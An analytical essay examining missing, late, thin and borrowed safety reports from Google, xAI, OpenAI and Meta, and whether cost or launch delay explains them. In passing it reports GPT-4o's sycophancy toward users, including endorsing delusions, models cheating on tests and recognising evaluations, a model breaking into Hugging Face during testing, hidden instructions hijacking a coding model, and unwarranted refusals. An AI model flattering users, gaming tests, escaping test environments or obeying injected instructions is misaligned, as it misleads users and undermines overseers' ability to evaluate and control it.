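This argument has some merit, because previews change quickly. Google released a new version of this one in May, about six weeks after the first, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. However, anyone could try the preview through Google's AI Studio, and the company announced that it was making the model widely available to American college students. The White House commitments apply to significant "public releases" and contain no exception for previews. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it.

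Google also published a full report only "once per model family". Models in a family have much in common, so a single report can avoid a lot of repetition. But Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had adapted to particular uses, such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. The report would also come late, because Google planned to publish it after the family became generally available, when many people would have been using the previews for months.

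Google's last defence was that it had tested the model before release, through what the spokesperson called "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In the card, Google describes assurance evaluations as checks by staff outside the development team, covering matters such as whether the model follows its content policies. It lists dangerous-capability evaluations separately. The spokesperson's statement could therefore be true even if Google had not finished the dangerous-capability tests when it made the model public.

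### Fuller reports from Gemini 3 Pro onward

Google did much better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025 with two documents. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it was giving more information than in previous cards, including about training data and intended uses. It put the dangerous-capability results in a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

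In this report Google explained how it reached its conclusions, which it had mostly not done in April. To judge the risk from hacking, for instance, its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. They asked experts what each stage of an attack had cost and estimated how much AI could reduce that cost. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set, compared with 4 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in what looks like the same set. In a newer set, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had again reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

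This time Google also included results from outside testers, who found that the model might save time for technically trained people working on chemical or biological weapons, but that it gave less skilled people minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google did not name the testers or make clear how many there were, referring only to "the third party evaluator(s)". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw no reason for the secrecy, since known testers could have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release.

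Rather worryingly, the report discloses that in the previous summer Google could not at first rule out that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google, 1 August 2025), had reached the critical level for weapons of mass destruction. Further analysis showed that the model had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level above it.

Google then changed how it measures this risk. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, it tries to estimate the additional harm a model would cause in the real world instead of looking mainly at what the model can do. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the weapons alert under the new method, though it did about as well as earlier Gemini models on a virology test and notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a genetic cloning test. The new method may well be more realistic,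 but because of the change, the absence of an alert is no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro has less relevant knowledge than earlier models.

### The Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons longer before it answers. Google released an updated version on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

This raised the question of whether Google had to run its safety tests again. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google runs a full set of dangerous-capability tests when it first releases a new frontier model. It reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and Google itself decides whether an increase is material.

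In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google about new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

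Google's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) fits this suspicion. It reports a full dangerous-capability evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro "focusing on Deep Think mode". An evaluation like that takes time, so Google probably had at least some of the results when it launched the update. But Google also wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first reply may have been imprecise rather than false.

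Comparing the two ARC-AGI-2 scores also exaggerates how much the update changed. One score comes from Deep Think and the other from Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, so part of the difference is due to Deep Think's extra reasoning time. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. Still, Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" its predecessor on a range of benchmarks, and evidently thought the new model different enough to need the full set of tests.

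The results were mostly reassuring. Deep Think mode was worse at hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the extra computing it used. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Pro at AI research tasks. In one, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances), including one called "oversight frequency". No earlier model could reliably solve these three. Google judged that the model did not reach the alert threshold, because its results on the other tests were inconsistent.

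If Gallagher is right, Google ran the tests but published the results a week late and gave a misleading answer in the meantime. That is a much smaller lapse than the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but harder to blame on cost, because Google had apparently already done nearly all of the work.

### Results taken from another model

Google's Flash models are smaller, cheaper and faster than its Pro models. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* does not report a full set of dangerous-capability results. It refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro and explains that Flash is less capable.

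Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, relies in the same way on the February tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" and wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no material advantage over it in the areas Google's framework covers. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level, Google was confident that Gemini 3.5 Flash wouldn't either.

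This is a reasonable way to save work. If Google's best model can't give a would-be terrorist much help with a biological weapon, a weaker model probably can't either. Even the Gemini 3 Pro report relies partly on tests of a "similar earlier version" of that model, with a few further checks on the final one. A developer that restarted its tests after every small change might never finish.

But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at hacking. Google wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", and hacking requires those skills. Google seems to have recognised the problem, because it ran additional cybersecurity tests on Flash. It reported in a single sentence, without scores, that the model was below the critical level.

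Tests of a stronger model are also a poor guide to how a weaker one behaves. Hidden instructions, for example, hijacked xAI's small Grok Code Fast 1 far more often than Grok 4. Google partly accounts for this by testing each Flash model separately for content safety. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Flash on text safety and the tone of its refusals, but it refused slightly more requests without good reason.

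A reader who wants to know how Google assessed Gemini 3.5 Flash has to piece the information together from four documents, two of which describe models with different abilities. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data and known limitations, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for dangerous capabilities. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the tests.

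Google depended on its Flash models for much of 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major release in June, which observers expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that model never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google released more Flash models instead, including those described in Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which give benchmark results from July and August.

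### Gemini 4

Google introduced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, but at first only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Mills reported that Google was also taking part in the American government's voluntary process for examining models before release. General access began on 13 October. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the same date for Argon's card. Dragan and Popa (2026) also published a blog post that day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

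The full results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The Argon report has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Google also examined whether the model could recognise that it was in a test and deliberately do badly, and whether it cheated on its tasks. Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process.

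Google took the same approach with a still stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October for selected cyber defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) noted that there was no technical report yet. Google said it wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's safeguards before a wider release, which followed on 10 November, as *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced. Google's list of cards had no entry for Carbon when its newest entry was from 5 November, but access was still restricted then, and Argon's card had come with that model's general release.

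Calling a model a "preview" is a more convincing defence when the model is released in two steps. In March 2025 Google used that defence for a model that anyone could try. Only a small, approved group of organisations received Argon and Carbon early, and Google could keep working on its reports during the two weeks or so before everyone else got access. Those organisations still had no published card to consult, but Google could brief a few partners privately more easily than millions of users.

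### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI was late with its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers with sources. Nolan and Kahn found that OpenAI published the system card weeks after it first released the tool in early 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and said it would not publish a safety report for it. It argued that the model was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a report on those two models when it released them on 16 April, the same day Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

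This argument is quite strong as a reading of OpenAI's promises, since the White House and Seoul commitments covered only models at or beyond the frontier, and GPT-4.1 wasn't even OpenAI's best. But the model was still an important product that many businesses could build on.

OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though not enough to count as unsafe under its own rules. Without a report, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to count as unsafe. The results for o3 might have offered some reassurance, much as Google uses results from its Pro models to support its safety claims about Flash. But Google also publishes a card for each Flash model that explains why the Pro results apply and adds some new tests. OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4.1 in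 a few pages.

That same week OpenAI revised its safety framework and removed persuasion, a model's ability to talk people into harmful actions or false beliefs, from the risks it would assess before release. Kahn and Nolan found experts divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising OpenAI for making its release policies clearer. A change like this can make future reports thinner without the company breaking a promise, because it has one fewer result to publish.

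Meta released Llama 4 in the same month with a model card about as short and general as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised it too. Meta couldn't claim that a fuller report would come before the real launch, because it had already let people download the model and run it on their own computers. A developer that does this can't take the model back if later tests go badly.

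### Four kinds of lapse

The cases so far fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What the public receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No safety report on the model | GPT-4.1; xAI's models before Grok 4 |
| Late | A report published after people could already use the model | Grok 4, Grok 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research |
| Thin | A report without the results needed to judge the danger | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card of April 2025; Llama 4 |
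| Borrowed | Dangerous-capability results from a different model | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

A single release can involve more than one of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no report for three weeks and then a thin one for three more. The Deep Think update relied on borrowed results for a week, at least by Google's first account, and if Gallagher is right, the proper results were late. Borrowing is the easiest of the four to defend because the developer says which model it tested, so readers can judge whether the comparison is fair.

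Some complaints don't fit in the table because they concern what a company did, not what it published. xAI published on time the score that put Grok Code Fast 1 over its honesty limit. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

The four kinds would save a developer different amounts of money. Borrowing saves the most obvious expense, a whole round of testing. A missing report saves the cost of writing it, and the cost of testing too if the developer did none. A thin report may save very little if the developer ran the tests but left out the results, as Google may have done in April 2025. A late report costs about as much to write as a punctual one, so a company that publishes it after six weeks has saved no money on the report, though it may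 have launched its product sooner.

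## The view that cost is rarely what stops firms

Writing a safety report costs very little compared with developing a leading AI model, yet Google and xAI both released models without one. It is tempting to conclude that expense is rarely the reason a developer leaves out a safety measure. The argument goes like this:

1. The measure that the company skipped was cheap.
2. The company could easily have afforded it.
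3. The company skipped it anyway.
4. So something other than cost decided the matter.

The general claim, that cost rarely stops companies from taking safety measures, needs a further step from these cases to all the others.

### Who argues something like this

The people who come closest to this view mostly want regulation. Some of them argue that without it, companies can choose whether to apply safety research. Only cautious companies will adopt the better safeguards that researchers invent, and doing so will slow them down and let reckless companies pull ahead. Good research combined with weak laws could therefore even put a more reckless company in the lead.

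This argument supports the idea that cheaper safety tools won't reach the companies that most need them. But it also depends on safeguards taking enough time or money to slow cautious companies down and put them behind. If every safeguard took as little time and money as a system card, a cautious company would lose almost nothing by adopting it.

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, argues for AI safety legislation in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He writes that "no company wants its models to cause harm", but that companies feel pressure to skip safety steps when their competitors do so and get to market first. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, took a similar position in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025, calling for minimum safety practices and a minimum testing period. Companies can be slow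 to copy even a cheap measure. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

Bores and Adler worry mainly about time, and whether time counts as a cost depends partly on the definition. The alignment tax includes time, so a company that skips a test to launch sooner is avoiding the tax, and cost in that sense explains its choice. The claim that cost is rarely the obstacle is plausible only if "cost" means money, including spending on salaries and computing.

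LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* describes a best case in which making a system safe doesn't reduce its performance, and concludes that nobody would then have a reason to deploy an unsafe one. The missing system cards cast doubt on this conclusion, because publishing a card doesn't reduce a model's performance, and some developers still didn't do it.

### The argument as an inequality

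Suppose a company takes a safety measure only when it expects to gain more than it loses. Let B be the benefit to the company, M the money it spends, D the cost of any delay, and L the disclosure cost, meaning the loss it expects from what a published report reveals or commits it to. The company acts if

B > M + D + L

B is a private benefit that includes customers' trust, fewer embarrassing failures, less trouble with regulators, and whatever value the company's leaders place on safety for its own sake. Harm to strangers counts only if the leaders care about it or expect it to hurt the company, for instance through lawsuits.

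If M is close to zero and the company still declines, then B can be at most slightly greater than D + L. Either the company sees little benefit in the measure, or it expects delay or disclosure to cost it a lot, or both. A company that expects to gain only $50,000 from a report will not write it if doing so would delay the launch by even a few hours.

The inequality describes a company that has weighed the measure and decided against it. Sometimes nobody at a company thinks of a test, or everyone assumes another team is running it. B is also only the company's estimate of what it will gain, which can be badly wrong.

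### Why being able to afford something is not enough

The second premise, that the company could easily have paid, doesn't rule out cost as the reason it skipped the test. A company with $10 billion in the bank would decline a $300,000 test if it expected the test to be worth only $200,000 after subtracting losses from delay and disclosure. Another billion dollars would not change that decision, but lowering the test's price to $100,000 would.

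This company has a slack budget, meaning that more money would not change its choice, although the price still matters to it. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank might value the same test at $1 million but be unable to pay for it, in which case a grant would help.

A developer's wealth shows only that a lack of funds did not stop it. The price made no difference only if the developer would have declined even at a much lower one. In the notation above, cutting the price to zero changes the decision only if B − D − L is more than zero but no more than M. If a report costs $1 million, making it free would persuade only the companies that expect to gain up to $1 million from publishing it, before paying for the report. Companies that expect a loss from publishing would still decline.

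This range narrows as the measure gets cheaper, so the argument depends heavily on its first premise, that the skipped measure was cheap.

### Trading safety against usefulness

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats these choices as trades in which a developer gives up some usefulness to gain some safety. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Usefulness can mean whatever the developer wants from its AI, such as speed of progress, so a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the company's work by 20% would.

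The developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, and this limit is its "safety budget". Within that limit, it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can therefore either invent measures with a better ratio or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice.

The post describes two situations in which the model works. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" agrees with the safety advocates about the risks but is under pressure, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the second, "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks, but the advocates have some influence. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes concessions up to a certain total cost. If the employees can choose the concessions, they will pick those they think reduce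 risk most within that limit.

In both situations, developers would first adopt the measures that add the most safety for the least lost usefulness. If a system card added a lot of safety and reduced usefulness very little, almost every developer in the model would publish one promptly. The missing cards therefore suggest that a card adds less safety than its supporters think, that it reduces usefulness more than its price suggests, or that developers don't choose in this efficient way.

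Redwood's author takes the last possibility seriously. The model does not hold when a developer is mainly responding to outsiders whose beliefs differ from those of the safety advocates, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, whether or not it reduces risk. According to the post, the usefulness lost is still "one important predictor" of whether people can get a company to adopt a measure, but it may explain less than half of the outcome. A demand is also more likely to succeed if it is easy to understand and verify, and if it appeals to the right groups.

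xAI went six weeks without publishing a system card for Grok 4, despite public criticism and even though anyone can check whether a card exists. Either the pressure was weak or xAI had a stronger reason to withhold the card.

Redwood's author thinks expense matters, and advises people who develop safety techniques to pay attention to whether these will be "incredibly inconvenient and expensive". The author still thinks a few people inside AI companies could reduce risk considerably with cheap techniques, but now puts relatively more hope in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

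### Pricing a system card

The card for Grok 4.5 can be used to estimate roughly what such a document costs. SpaceXAI reported 31 tests in 22 pages and cited 18 public benchmarks and datasets. In about 17 of the tests, the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks such as fixing software. The rest mostly involve answering questions or refusing harmful requests.

Developers charge for their models by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. According to Spheron's *Grok 4.5 API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs (2026)* (2026), a blog post by a company that rents out computing power, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. The estimate below uses the $6 rate for all tokens, which overstates the cost because agents read far more than they write. It also assumes that an employee costs $20,000 a week, or about $1 million a year.

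| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and checking the tests | 31 staff-weeks, one per test | $620,000 |
| Writing and reviewing the card | 11 staff-weeks, half a week per page | $220,000 |
| Computing for 17 agent tests | 500 tasks each, three attempts, 2 million tokens per attempt | $306,000 |
| Computing for 14 other tests | 2,000 questions each, five attempts, 10,000 tokens per attempt | $8,400 |
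| Total | 42 staff-weeks and about 52 billion tokens | About $1.15 million |

The research group Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. It estimated that xAI had used 246 million hours of computing on H100 chips, which rent for about $2 an hour. The card for Grok 4.5 would cost roughly a quarter of 1% of the training cost. This comparison mixes two models, but Grok 4's own card was much shorter and presumably cheaper.

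Both figures could be well off. Epoch AI relied on xAI's public statements, which it called "often vague". It also notes in a topic overview that training the final version of a model comes only after much longer research and development, so Grok 4 must have cost more than $490 million in total. The number of staff-weeks is the least certain part of the card estimate, because designing a new test can take months. But even if the card cost ten times as much, that would be only about 2.4% of the training cost.

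The estimate leaves out some of the most expensive tests, such as trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help. But it includes many tests that have little to do with safety. Only 15 of the 31 are in the card's sections on safety and behaviour. Outside companies also ran some of the coding and office tests. A developer can reuse most of its setup for the next model.

SpaceXAI could certainly have afforded a card. Its parent company, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it listed on the stock market on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Grok 4.5 launched less than four weeks later. xAI was a separate company when it released Grok 4, but if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, it had just spent several hundred times the price of a card on training.

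These figures support the first two premises for a card of this kind, but they don't include the value of time. Ten people would need about a month to do 42 staff-weeks of work, and if the launch had to wait for them, the delay could easily cost more than their salaries.

### A missing test for flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI skipped a test that would have cost much less than a system card. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the new version was extremely sycophantic, flattering people and even endorsing their delusions. According to reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a business idea for selling excrement on a stick, and when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it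 was proud of them.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even rare sycophantic responses could reach many people. Simon Willison, a software developer, told Fortune (2025) that it was like having "a digital yes-man available 24/7", and worried that people would make important decisions based on advice meant only to please them.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. That Friday it published a fairly candid explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believed that this change, together with others, had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy under control.

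Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the update, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in A/B tests and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

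The risk was already known. *Towards Understanding* (2023) had found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested, and had shown that both people and the automated judges used in training sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic". Georgetown Law lists two free sets of questions for testing this behaviour.

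Cost is a very poor explanation for the missing test. At Grok 4.5's later price, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from OpenAI's model would have cost about $6, or $60 at ten times that price. Staff would also have had to choose the questions and mark the answers, but that need not have taken long. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a new test of whether models validate irrational beliefs and go along with conspiratorial thinking, and it was published on 30 April, five days after the update.

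OpenAI's account suggests that it did not see much value in such a test. It had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made them part of its pre-launch checks. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track its overall progress. In terms of the inequality, OpenAI either underestimated B or never weighed the test. After a public embarrassment and a rollback that took about 24 hours, the test would have looked well worth running.

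But a test might not have prevented the launch. OpenAI had already overruled its doubtful experts because users liked the update. A bad score would have been harder to dismiss than the experts' impressions, but acting on it would have meant withholding a product that seemed popular. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over such problems, even when the A/B results were good.

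### Adler's tests after the rollback

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Adler wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. Adler wondered what such a test would have shown, and whether restoring the old version had solved the problem. Adler had tested ChatGPT independently and described the results as "extremely weird".

Tangermann, in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*, quotes Adler as concluding that ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected" them. Adler also thought OpenAI had not known how serious the problem was until people complained on sites such as Reddit.

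In Tangermann's own informal trial, the model was still erratic. ChatGPT enthusiastically praised a plan to peel other people's oranges for money and congratulated the user on quitting a job to pursue it. But when the user proposed a business where people would mail the coins from their piggy banks to a central office, ChatGPT warned that the postage could cost more than the coins were worth. The trial covered only a few conversations, but anyone who had tried only the second idea would have thought the problem was solved.

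Adler's experience suggests that a problem can be cheap to test for even when it is expensive to fix. Adler, a former employee, was able to test the model from outside the company within ten days of the start of the rollback. OpenAI, with full access to the model, apparently still hadn't fixed it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, said a full solution would need "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained".

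A company may avoid a cheap test if it fears that the result will be expensive to act on. Once it knows about a problem, it has to fix it, delay the launch or release the model anyway. OpenAI gave no sign that it had reasoned this way about sycophancy. But a $60 computing bill would understate the cost of testing if a bad score led to months of retraining.

### From cheap measures to expensive ones

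On the evidence so far, cost probably wasn't what kept Google or xAI from publishing a system card, or OpenAI from running a sycophancy test. But all of these measures were cheap, so these cases can't show whether cost keeps firms from taking expensive ones.

More demanding measures differ from documentation on almost every part of the inequality. Monitoring a model in use requires computing power for as long as customers use it. Extra safeguards may block some legitimate requests and drive away the customers who made them. A firm that holds back a finished product gives up its revenue, possibly to a competitor. For measures like these, M or D could be large enough to stop even a very rich company from adopting them.

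Some evidence suggests that money limits the more demanding kinds of testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Testing had also become more hazardous. The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. To avoid such accidents, developers may have to pay for more secure test environments.

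Testers can be short of time and computing even when the developer could afford the testing. Some work for outside groups with far less money than the companies whose models they study. A developer could pay for their computing and give them more time, so part of the shortage may reflect how much the developer values the work.

Developers do sometimes take expensive measures, such as OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, so a high price doesn't always stop a rich developer. To learn how often it does, one would also have to know which measures OpenAI considered and rejected.

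Outsiders seldom learn that a developer has rejected a safety measure because it was too expensive. Developers had promised to publish safety reports, so people noticed when one was missing, and journalists wrote about it. But a company that privately decides against a monitoring system because it would use too many chips has usually broken no promise that journalists could report. The public record therefore contains many more refusals of cheap measures than of expensive ones.

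Routine compliance also gets little attention. Even xAI, one of the best-known offenders, appears to have had a card ready by launch day for four of the seven models from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 whose release and card dates can be compared. A list of scandals alone would omit those four and make it look as if low cost did nothing to encourage publication. Both kinds of selection make cost seem less important than it is.

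A fairer test would follow one measure at one company as the price of that measure changed, and xAI's use of the alignment audit comes fairly close. The free software from researchers at Anthropic may well have encouraged xAI to run an audit for Grok 4.20, since the company did not have to build its own. But xAI left the audit out of the Grok 4.5 card three months later, when it could have reused the adapted software at little expense.

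## The view that launch delay, staff time and friction are the real costs

A system card costs little to write, but a company may lose far more if it holds back a new model until the card is ready. The strongest argument that cost is the obstacle is therefore about launch delay and staff time. A leading model leads the market only briefly, and the few people who can test it properly are soon needed for the next one. A rich company can be as short of time as a poor one, and each day of delay may cost it more because it has more sales to lose.

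### What a two-week wait would cost

Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $5 million a day, on top of what customers would have paid for the old one. The figure is invented, but it shows how the sum works. The safety report takes two weeks. If the company finishes the model, then writes the report and only then launches, it gives up

14 days × $5 million = $70 million

This is about 60 times the earlier estimate of $1.15 million for preparing a card. At this rate, a six-hour delay costs more than preparing the card.

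The calculation counts the sales as lost rather than postponed, which is realistic if the delay doesn't also push back the model's replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. A two-week wait would take almost a fifth off a 75-day selling life. Some customers might also switch permanently to a competitor during the wait. However, the $70 million is revenue, so if half of it would have gone on running the model, the company loses $35 million in profit.

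### Writing the report during training

Staff can do much of the work while the model is still training. They can choose and build the tests, describe the training data and draft most of the text. They can also test an unfinished version and then check whether the final one behaves differently. The table below is based on the same figure of $5 million a day and the assumption that staff can do ten of the fourteen days' work before training ends.

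| How the company schedules the work | Days the launch waits | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after training | 14 | $70 million |
| Set-up and drafting during training, all tests afterwards | 4 | $20 million |
| Most tests on a late version, one day of checks on the final model | 1 | $5 million |
| The same, with the checks done while other staff prepare the launch | 0 | None |

A company can also avoid the delay by launching on time and publishing the report two weeks later, if no law forbids it. This may appeal mainly because it takes no planning. A company that changes its launch date at short notice, or decides at the last moment which version to release, may struggle to have the report ready by launch.

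Delay is therefore a good explanation for a report that is missing on launch day, but not for one that is still missing a month later, because by then the model is on sale and the report can no longer delay the launch. Google took about three weeks to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI took six to publish the one for Grok 4, and lost sales can't explain most of that time.

If a developer tests early, the results may not apply to the model people actually use. OpenAI faced this criticism in December 2024, when it released the full version of its reasoning model o1 and readers of the system card noticed that it had run the safety tests on a different version.

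Some evaluators want to test during training anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a clever misaligned model could do harm during training or in the developer's own tests, before any customer uses it. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. If developers followed Hobbhahn's advice, they would finish much of the testing well before it could delay a launch.

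### Less time for testing

Testers seem to have had less and less time. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test OpenAI's models and that the testing was less thorough than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The newspaper published its article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released its model o3.

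OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one saying that the company should now be more cautious, not less. METR had about three weeks to test o3.

The sources also said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is some of the most direct evidence that the wish to avoid delay affects safety work, although it comes from anonymous people. The contrast with GPT-4 fits this explanation, because OpenAI tested that model before any competitor had released a comparable one and so could wait six months without losing many customers.

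OpenAI still published its report on o3 the day it released the model, although time pressure may have made the tests behind the report less thorough.

Outside testers were still complaining in July 2026, when several told Axios that they had much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, and they soon reached the developer's usage limit.

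The earlier estimate for a card assumed 17 agent tests of 3 billion tokens each. If the developer limits a tester to 1 million tokens a minute, one test takes 50 hours and all 17 take about five weeks. A tester with five days could finish two. More money wouldn't speed this up, but a higher limit from the developer would.

Models have also become harder to test. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that they increasingly cheat. When a model recognises a test, testers have to work out how it would behave with no sign that it was being watched, which probably takes longer than scoring its answers.

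Some tests are expensive even for a fairly large organisation. A client asked EquiStamp, Chris Canal's AI evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking test. In the new version, a model would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has made public. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the earlier estimate for the whole card. When Canal raised the problem with a leading AI company, it replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would cost the tester less but increase the risk to other people.

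Chan pointed out that companies choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan attributed the short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests to this dependence. A developer that gives testers three days may be protecting its launch date. The benefit of also making them share a slow connection is less clear, unless the developer is very short of computing power.

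### Too few people

Even a well-funded company needs time to hire experienced safety staff. By the earlier estimate, a card takes 42 staff-weeks, so a company that releases a flagship model every 75 days would need about four people working on cards all year.

xAI may not have had many more than that. In his post of summer 2025, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote that the company had "only a few safety staff", without giving a number. He argued that it therefore did no safety research and couldn't put any but trivial protections in place. This would help explain why the first Grok 4 card was still missing weeks after the launch. If the people who could write it were also building filters and preparing for the next model, the card might have had to wait its turn.

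But xAI had its next three model cards ready by launch day, so even a small team could apparently keep up when the cards were short and reused the same tests.

A company also chooses how many safety staff to employ. Recruiting specialists takes time, but xAI was about two years old when it released Grok 4, and it had hired enough engineers to train a leading model. Stein-Perlman doubted that more safety staff would have been enough, because he thought xAI also lacked "the understanding or will" to prepare for serious risks. If he was right, the small team partly reflected the company's priorities, and a grant to hire more people might not have changed much.

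### Tests that people put off

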